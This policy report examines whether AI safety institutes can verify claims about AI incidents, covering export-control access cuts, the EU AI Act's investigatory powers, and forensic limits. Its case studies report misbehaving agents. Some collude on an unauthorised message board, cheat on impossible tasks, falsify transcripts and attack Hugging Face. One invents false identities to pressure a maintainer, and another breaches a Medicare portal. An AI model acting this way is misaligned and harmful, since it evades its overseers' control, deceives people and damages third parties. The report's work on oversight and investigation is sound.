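In September 2026, UK AISI faced the prospect of losing access to American models. The US government had already cut off foreign users once that summer. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter followed a warning to officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

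According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords four days later that UK AISI had tested both before their release. Another speaker in the debate said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The administration eased the controls for selected partners on 26 June. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* (2026) reports that the administration had backed down by 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to work closely with Washington on safety.

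On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and UK AISI did not receive it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. British officials told the Financial Times, which reported the news, that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of that report, adds that some officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, though nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

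Britain's Cabinet Office responded that the institute had tested a different model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its release the previous week. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safe. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* does not quote him on whether the institute would get the model.

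The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller explanation in a letter to the Commons business committee. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. So Anthropic had kept the model from every foreign organisation, including the other non-US institutes in the Network, not just from UK AISI.

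The committee was already having trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had asked for one in July. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had not been confirmed until that week, and the institute had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

The dispute grew on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, and Business Standard carried Bloomberg's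 story.

A senior American official justified the request by saying that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The administration also made a security argument. Bloomberg reported that officials wanted to make sure the models were secure before sharing them, but the Reuters report published by CNA said they wanted to make sure US systems were secure. The Reuters wording suggests that they wanted to give American organisations time to strengthen their defences before a powerful hacking tool spread further.

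Both versions are reasonable. Someone had bypassed Anthropic's safeguards in June, and each additional organisation with access is another place a model might leak from. The argument is weaker for models already on the market, because British testers could presumably have used the public versions. They would mainly have missed early access and the versions with fewer safeguards.

Britain still had good reason to worry, because its officials would have less warning of what the newest models could do to British hospitals and banks. The timing was also embarrassing, because Burnham had just presented Britain at the United Nations as an "honest broker" on AI and proposed a leading role for the institute. The government publicly played the matter down and said the institute was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

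On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about it. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Narayan's lobbying brought about the change. LBC also states as fact that the White House's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The American official's remark about a standing policy makes that plausible, but Anthropic had not confirmed it.

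Narayan announced on 12 October that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that Google had said it would restrict this model to a vetted group of cyber security experts, so the institute's access was a real gain. But reports of the White House's request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model does not show that the institute had received what those two companies held back. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not specify all the models under evaluation. Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

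### A verifier that someone else can cut off

The White House had a plausible security reason for its request, and it would probably have one in an emergency too. Suppose Washington announced that an American model had escaped and asked Congress for exceptional powers. UK AISI would be an obvious choice for a second opinion, but Washington could ask the developer not to share the model while the danger lasted. People abroad would have no way to tell whether the request was meant to protect the public or to keep Washington's claim from being checked. Washington could also make such a request to shield the developer if Britain blamed an American model for an attack.

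When no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, the US centre was the only Network member that could have examined it. A joint finding about the model would have relied on that centre's work alone, and the centre belonged to the government that was controlling access.

Even if the dispute ends well, it can take too long to resolve. Almost six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement, and a legislature with 72 hours to vote could not wait for a minister's lobbying to succeed. Investigators could also lose access without any bad faith by the developer. A developer that believes its model is attacking people ought to shut it down, as Anthropic did for a different reason in June, and investigators will then have nothing to test unless the company keeps a copy running for them.

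During a suspension, UK AISI would keep its staff, its methods and its results from earlier models, and it could still judge a claim about a model it had examined. For a newer model, it could say what the previous version had been able to do and make clear that it was extrapolating.

That depends on the institute being open about what it has and has not seen. In September the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so Members of Parliament could not tell which of the newest models their own experts could test. In an emergency they would need to know this on the first day, before deciding how much weight to give the institute's opinion.

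## Whether any institute can compel evidence

Compulsory powers, such as the subpoena, would take away a developer's freedom to refuse an institute. They give an investigator legal authority to demand documents, logs, model access or testimony, with a penalty for refusal. Among the Network's ten members, only the European Commission has powers close to what an emergency would require, and it has them to regulate companies.

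### What investigators would have to be able to demand

In the hypothetical blackout, the evidence is in several hands. The developer has some of it, and so do the grid operator, the cloud company whose computers the agent ran on, and the government that announced the emergency. Investigators would need five things from them:

- Logs. The developer's logs record the agent's instructions and commands, and the grid operator's record what happened to the switches. Investigators need both sets, because either party could have lost or edited its own.
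- Model versions. They need the exact version that was running, with its tools and settings, even if the developer has since replaced it.
- Compute records. A cloud company knows which customer rented which machines and when. This is some of the best evidence on whether copies of the agent are still running, and who is paying for them.
- Witnesses. An engineer can explain a gap in a log. An official can explain what the government knew when it made its announcement.
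- Preservation. Everyone who holds evidence must keep it until investigators have seen it.

Preservation is the most urgent, because evidence can disappear without anyone acting in bad faith. Many computer systems overwrite old logs automatically, and engineers who rebuild a damaged server usually destroy the traces on it. The American practices of October 2026 ask developers to keep such material, but they don't cover a power company's logs.

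### Britain: two questions and no commitment

In November 2024, Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the new Labour government would legislate to make developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. No such law followed. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the frustration of peers who were still waiting for the legislation in September 2026 and had seen no progress under Andy Burnham either.

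By then, ministers had stopped repeating the promise. Clark's July 2025 answer on statutory powers did not mention the institute. A second question, in October 2025, was whether the institute's advisory role would grow to include "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, described the institute's research on cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems and, like Clark, left most regulation to existing regulators at the point of use. Neither minister said no, but neither answer would have helped an institute that needed evidence.

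The point-of-use argument is sensible for most AI. A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI tester does, and it already has powers over them. But the argument works badly for control incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a developer's own test environment, so nobody was using them in a way that would have put a sector regulator in charge.

In May 2026 an MP again pressed the matter, asking whether voluntary commitments were now insufficient, according to the exchange published by Westminster Brief. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said the institute's pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Kanishka Narayan replied that a number of those cases were already illegal. He also praised the institute as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the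 frontier companies before they deployed their models. That was his best argument for the voluntary approach, but less than four months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, classes the institute among "advisory bodies, offices or processes", which was still accurate in 2026. In October Narayan promised to amend the pending cyber security bill so that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, though many details were unsettled. Until Parliament passes such an amendment, UK AISI can request all five kinds of evidence but cannot compel anyone to provide them.

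### The United States: no subpoena and no statute

The US centre is in the same position and has even less basis in law. It has no subpoena power. Transformer found that no statute sets out its responsibilities, and that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally obliged to listen to it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress was considering a bill in July 2026 to write the centre into law. But the bill would mostly have let the centre continue its existing work with more money and security.

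NIST, the centre's parent agency, has subpoena power when it investigates building failures. Congress granted this power in the National Construction Safety Team Act, passed after the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, which lets NIST require witnesses and evidence. NIST can therefore compel the owner of a collapsed apartment block to produce engineering records, but if an AI agent shut down a city's electricity, NIST's AI specialists would have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

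The Trump administration has continued to prefer voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, his administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The European exception

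The European Commission is the only Network member that joined with a regulator's powers. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act against companies that put general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on the EU market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the Act applies to these companies whether or not they are established in the EU, so being American does not exempt OpenAI or Anthropic.

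The three most relevant articles in the European Commission's online edition of the Act are *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations of models, and *Article 101* on fines.

Officials can use Article 91 to demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information they need to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power should normally cover a developer's incident logs. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, and what an agent did during an escape is relevant to whether its developer met that duty.

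If the company's answers are not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientific advisers. This second ground matters more for emergencies because the office does not first have to find gaps in what the company supplied, though it must still consult a board of member states' representatives.

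Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials can ask to inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it, and can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would stop a developer under suspicion from watching the investigation and preparing excuses. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

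The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a good safeguard for a verifier, but it could count against some of the best-qualified people, because frontier developers are among the main customers for outside testing.

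*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay", even if nobody has asked for it. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only enforce it from 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access can now be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

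### The first requests

The Commission used these powers almost at once. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a later date, 29 August, and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. The other covered copyright and training data, and Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 companies only to that set, so it is uncertain how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

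These requests were binding, but the Commission described them on 1 September as preliminary to a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name the recipients at first. By October it was publicly seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic over AI attacks, as cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The European regulator was therefore asking about real incidents within three months of gaining its powers. Neither UK AISI nor the US centre could have required a company to answer such questions.

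A legal right to access a model is of limited use without somewhere secure to run it. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in mid-September the Commission was still building its own test environments for advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. So the member with the strongest powers was still catching up with UK AISI in its practical ability to test models.

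### Where the European powers stop

The AI Office has strong powers to obtain logs and model versions that the developer holds, but its powers over the other evidence on the list are more limited. It can ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts a provider's model. Article 91 requests go to the provider, however, so the Office can't use them to get evidence from an unrelated cloud company that has unknowingly rented machines to a runaway copy, or to get the grid operator's logs.

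Whether the office can interview witnesses depends on the kind of product involved. According to Mondaq, a newer provision, Article 75a, lets the office interview people and inspect premises only when it is investigating certain AI systems, including those a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The power could therefore cover a developer's own agent, but might not cover the model alone or an agent another firm built on it.

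Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not mention an order to preserve evidence. The Commission can impose urgent interim measures where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Act doesn't limit these measures to taking a model off the market. The Commission could try to use them to stop a developer from deleting its records. It would first need a prima facie finding that the developer had broken the Act, which may be hard to make on the first day, when nobody knows whose agent was involved.

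Another difficulty is that the Act may not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer whose agent escaped during internal testing could argue that the rules did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. That reply seems reasonable, but a company facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court.

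The most important limit is that these articles let the Commission check whether providers comply with the AI Act, but don't provide for checking a government's claim. Suppose an EU member state announced that an AI agent had caused a blackout in its capital. The AI Office could question the developer, but it could not use these articles to make the government hand over its evidence. The office might also decide whether the developer had broken the rules without determining whether the attack happened as the government described.

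An exemption for national security narrows the powers further. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the clause that exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and argues that the line between national and public security is hard to draw in practice. A government that wanted to keep the AI Office away from a military system would cite that clause first.

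The office could also struggle to publish what it learned. Once it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, it generally cannot disclose business secrets or other confidential information from the file, and it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. These rules are fair for imposing a fine, but 21 days is far too long for a legislature that votes in 72 hours. The Commission can, however, set a shorter deadline when it first demands access to a model.

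### Japan, South Korea and the rest

Japan's AI law of 2025 gives the government a role in investigating but no real power to compel evidence. Article 16 requires the state to analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and to offer guidance and advice based on its findings. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no penalty for those that don't. The investigative role belongs to the government as a whole, not to Japan AISI.

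South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, goes further by letting the science minister demand materials from AI companies and send officials into their premises when the minister suspects a breach of certain duties. The Act also provides for a safety institute, but it gives the investigative powers to the minister. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

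| Member | Host | Legal basis of the institute | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | None known |
| Canada | Industry department | Government decision | None known |
| European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | AI Act | Information and model access from providers, backed by fines |
| France | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision | None known of its own |
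| Japan | Technology agency under the economy ministry | Government decision | None; the state may investigate, without penalties |
| Kenya | Digital ministry | No statute known | None known |
| Singapore | University centre backed by the digital ministry | Government decision | None known |
| South Korea | Research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act | Held by the science minister |
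| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Government decision | None |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Government decision | None |

### Evidence that somebody else has chosen

Other parts of government can obtain evidence that the institutes cannot. Police can get search warrants, intelligence agencies can intercept communications, and competition and consumer agencies can demand company records. In 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). An institute could therefore take part in an investigation by lending its experts to an agency with these powers.

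The agency decides what to collect and what to pass on, based on its own purpose. A prosecutor looks for evidence of a crime, and a consumer agency investigates whether a company misled its customers. Neither would necessarily ask for the records that could settle whether an AI agent acted without instructions.

In the blackout case, the police might give the institute forty log files that show an AI agent moving through the grid operator's network, but withhold another that shows someone abroad logging in with a stolen password and starting the agent. If the institute truthfully reported that the forty files were consistent with an AI agent's behaviour, the government would announce by the evening that its experts had confirmed a rogue AI attack. Without the power to demand the missing file, the institute could do little more to protect itself than publish a list of what it had asked for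 and not received.

### Would compulsion get more than cooperation?

The voluntary approach has a good record. UK AISI was finding weaknesses in unreleased models, with the developers' help, before the Commission's enforcement powers had begun. A legal demand tends to make companies more guarded. Mondaq, for instance, advises them to review their answers to the Commission thoroughly in-house before submitting them, because mistakes could lead to fines. That is sound legal advice, but it would delay an investigator who needed a straight answer the same afternoon.

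However, a legal duty need not stop developers from cooperating. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report had applied for a year, and the Commission's power to fine them was due to begin within days. This suggests that developers will still talk to an authority that can punish them, though it doesn't prove that the law worked, since the companies may have come forward anyway.

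The record of voluntary cooperation also comes from situations in which the developer had something to gain. Testing before release helps a company fix its product and gives it good publicity. An investigation after a fatal blackout offers no such benefit. A company whose engineers had ignored warnings for a week might hand over a summary and a patched model but leave out the messages containing those warnings. Investigators who relied on goodwill would probably never learn that the messages existed.

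Under the AI Act, the same company would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. Concealment could still be rational, because 3% of turnover could be less than the company would lose in lawsuits over the deaths. An investigator would sometimes need the power to enter the building and copy the records, which police forces have for the same reason.

Claims are harder to verify when the government has something to hide, and powers over companies then help only in checking that the developer has handed over all its evidence. If ministers have exaggerated an attack, the developer's logs may contradict them, and the developer will probably be glad to share those logs because they clear its model. But a sceptic would ask whether any were missing, and only an investigator with compulsory powers could answer confidently.

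The grid operator, the security services and ministers would hold the remaining evidence. No institute in the Network can compel its own government to produce it, and an institute inside a ministry would be unlikely to try. Legislators are better placed to obtain it. Congress can subpoena officials and documents, although administrations have often resisted for months. In the 72-hour case, legislators could act faster by withholding the votes the government needs until it hands over the logs.

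## Forensic skill, and who established the facts in 2026

If legislators get the logs, someone still has to work out from them what happened. This is forensic work, which governments did not create the institutes to do.

An evaluation measures what a model can do, while a forensic investigation reconstructs what a model did on one occasion. Evaluators choose the task, decide what to record, and can repeat the run a hundred times to report how often the model succeeds. Investigators start with a setup that someone else built and whatever records have survived, and they can't rerun the event. They have to report the sequence of events, with evidence for each step and a clear statement of what might be missing.

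Institute staff already have some of the skills an investigation needs. They know how to run a suspect model and have experience reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. But Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier evaluation methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. Investigators also need ordinary computer forensics, such as copying a damaged server without altering it and tracing where a connection came from. National cyber security agencies have much more practice at that than the institutes.

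### Why an agent's actions are hard to reconstruct

Investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident because the system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's account of NIST's report on its May 2026 incident workshop.

An AI agent that misbehaves on a task may behave perfectly when given the same task again, whereas engineers can often reproduce an ordinary software crash by repeating the input. If an agent misbehaves in 8% of its runs, an investigator who repeats the task five times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A few failed attempts to reproduce an incident are therefore weak evidence that the model was not responsible.

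Records of the original run may also be missing. Workshop participants warned that conventional security tools, which monitor networks, devices and user accounts, may miss a hidden command that reached an agent or an unauthorised action that the agent took. They wanted operators to record the agent's reasoning as well. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity went further in an abstract that NIST (2026) published before the workshop, arguing that forensics "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". He presumably meant a saved copy of everything needed to replay the run, including the model version, its settings, its instructions and what its tools returned. If the operator hasn't saved these, even a highly skilled investigator who arrives a week later can do little.

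Even complete records may be split among several companies. A hospital might buy a scheduling agent from a software firm that rents the model through a cloud company, which gets it from the developer. After an incident, the hospital would need records from all three, though its contract is probably only with the software firm. Workshop participants wanted such contracts to include audit rights and promises to preserve evidence. Those terms would help the hospital more than they would help an institute, which is not a party to the contract.

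The records can also contain private information. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between protecting that information and keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators. An institute that asked the hospital for its agent's transcripts would also be asking for patients' details. NIST has set no deadlines for its planned guidance on logging and forensic evidence.

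The workshop collected practitioners' views and did not measure how often these problems occur. Still, investigators ran into most of them within three months.

### Budgets and staff

Either of the two leading institutes could hire forensic specialists, but the American one has little money to do it with.

Published comparisons of UK AISI's funding with the US centre's differ mostly because they count the American budget differently. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's in November 2026, using the centre's regular allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. It put the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, since the loan covers two years. UK AISI's £66 million is roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound,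 which is between eight and nine times the smaller American figure and almost six times the larger one.

Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times the centre's staff. That ratio may include non-technical staff, so dividing UK AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff by three would not give a reliable headcount for the centre. Transformer found that people widely regarded the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended). The bill before Congress in July would have raised the centre's funding to $20 million. None of these figures shows how many people at either institute could run a forensic investigation.

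A large investigation could use up such a budget within weeks. In autumn 2026 OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of its data for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At $500,000 a day, the US centre's annual $10 million would last 20 days. An institute investigating a single event would have far less to search, but it would probably still need to borrow computing power from a developer.

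### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face detected the July breach and shut the agents out on 13 July. It had its own records of the intrusion, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions and their messages to each other.

OpenAI carried out an investigation and published a technical report in late August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes how it also let in three outsiders. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in all, and they published on 26 August.

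Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased internal model and 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the investigators couldn't exclude a small contribution from other models.

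They also looked at who was behind the attack. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had given nearly all of these agents a hacking exercise, with clear instructions to solve it in one intended way. Some exercises turned out to be impossible, and the agents given those began looking for ways to cheat. Once the agents were in contact, some assigned work to others, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face may have been acting on another agent's request. Only someone with the agents' instructions and messages could have established who had directed the attack.

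The way the team obtained its evidence is a useful model for a verifier. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection couldn't show how many agents took part, because it left out any that the search missed. After the team raised the problem, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by the simpler test of whether the agent had used the message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

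An institute could run the same check on a claimant who hands over all but one of its log files, if it has a second set of records to compare them with. OpenAI supplied both sets in its own case, but the transcripts matched Hugging Face's own statement of when it had cut the agents off.

The records had other defects. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out more skilful ones that they had missed.

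Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made errors that the team didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models behind the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that it might have misled them deliberately. The American incident practices, published that October, recommend cross-checking with a different family of model.

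OpenAI also limited the scope of the inquiry, excluding its safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of its own investigation. The team could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR considers such access necessary for a thorough investigation, along with full transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to search the training data. The team got the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but could not search the training data.

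OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It let the team quote 30 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also worried that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had affected judgement calls in the drafting, although they stood by their findings. An institute that relies on voluntary access would face the same pressure.

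None of the three investigators came from an institute. They were unpaid, but used free computing from OpenAI worth an estimated $400,000, about 4% of the US centre's annual allocation. Either institute could probably have afforded an investigation of this size, but OpenAI decided whom to admit.

### UK AISI investigates itself

UK AISI had its own incident that month. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of its test systems. Within minutes, the people running the test began reviewing the agent's actions and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and offer to improve). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

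Over the following days, staff went through all 122 runs of the test, which covered seven models. They scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts analyse them. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. The institute published its account a week after the alert, on 4 August according to Cyber Daily.

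The institute worked quickly and was open about its mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered that decision soon enough as models became more capable. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute also said what it had not established, including when the agent understood that it was acting on real people and how far it believed the exercise was fictional. A verifier in an emergency would need to be as clear about what it did not know.

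But the institute had chosen the task, run the agents and kept the records, so it needed nobody's permission to look at anything. It would rarely have that advantage again. The episode is good evidence that its staff can read transcripts and reconstruct events under pressure, but it gives little indication of how they would manage with someone else's incomplete logs.

The institute was also investigating its own failure. Its agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, but nobody noticed for three days, until general security monitoring alerted staff. People outside the institute stopped some of the worst attempts. The institute itself decided which actions to count as unsanctioned, how serious each one was and how to describe the event. It wrote that the incident had occurred in "a controlled evaluation". That description was generous, because the agents had spent three days misbehaving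 on the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote the following day that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

Outsiders confirmed parts of the story. GitHub, which hosted the project, agreed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Mint (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership and that OpenAI published its own account of its model's behaviour. Neither developer seems to have disputed the findings about its own models. The institute also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which was the right decision, but the two had not yet settled the review's scope. In the meantime, the public had to rely mainly on the institute's own account.

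The institute's openness has some value as a precedent, though it may have had little choice, since GitHub and the project's maintainers already knew that something had happened. For verifying an emergency, the failure of containment may matter more than the institute's candour. Investigators would have to run the suspect model, perhaps with its safeguards off and with the tools it had used in the attack. A developer could cite the July 2026 incident as a reason to withhold such a model, and a government that disliked the institute's findings could cite it to discredit them. The institute has promised to restrict internet access more tightly and monitor its tests live. Whether outsiders find those changes convincing will probably depend on METR's review.

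### The Australian Medicare portal

In Australia, the victim did not notice the breach. On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face breach, and had documented it by 12 August. It then waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They began validating it on 14 September, after a weekend, and confirmed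 the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Careful investigators often think that way, but here the delay left the victim with an open weakness for another month. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also agreed that without the email Australia might never have discovered the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already said that investigators would examine why government systems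 missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI had the agent's records, and Services Australia had the server. Services Australia checked OpenAI's report against its own system, and the government then opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor and said personal Medicare details did not appear to be affected. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

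Australia's institute took part later, in the government's rapid review of its arrangements for such incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's department ran the review with the Signals Directorate, the institute, Services Australia and two other bodies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and published them, but it did not publish the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institute examined the agent's records, advised on policy or just attended meetings. They also have no independent account to compare with OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

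The recommendations Australia accepted might help next time. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. However, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the recommendations set no start date and only ask officials to consider reporting requirements.

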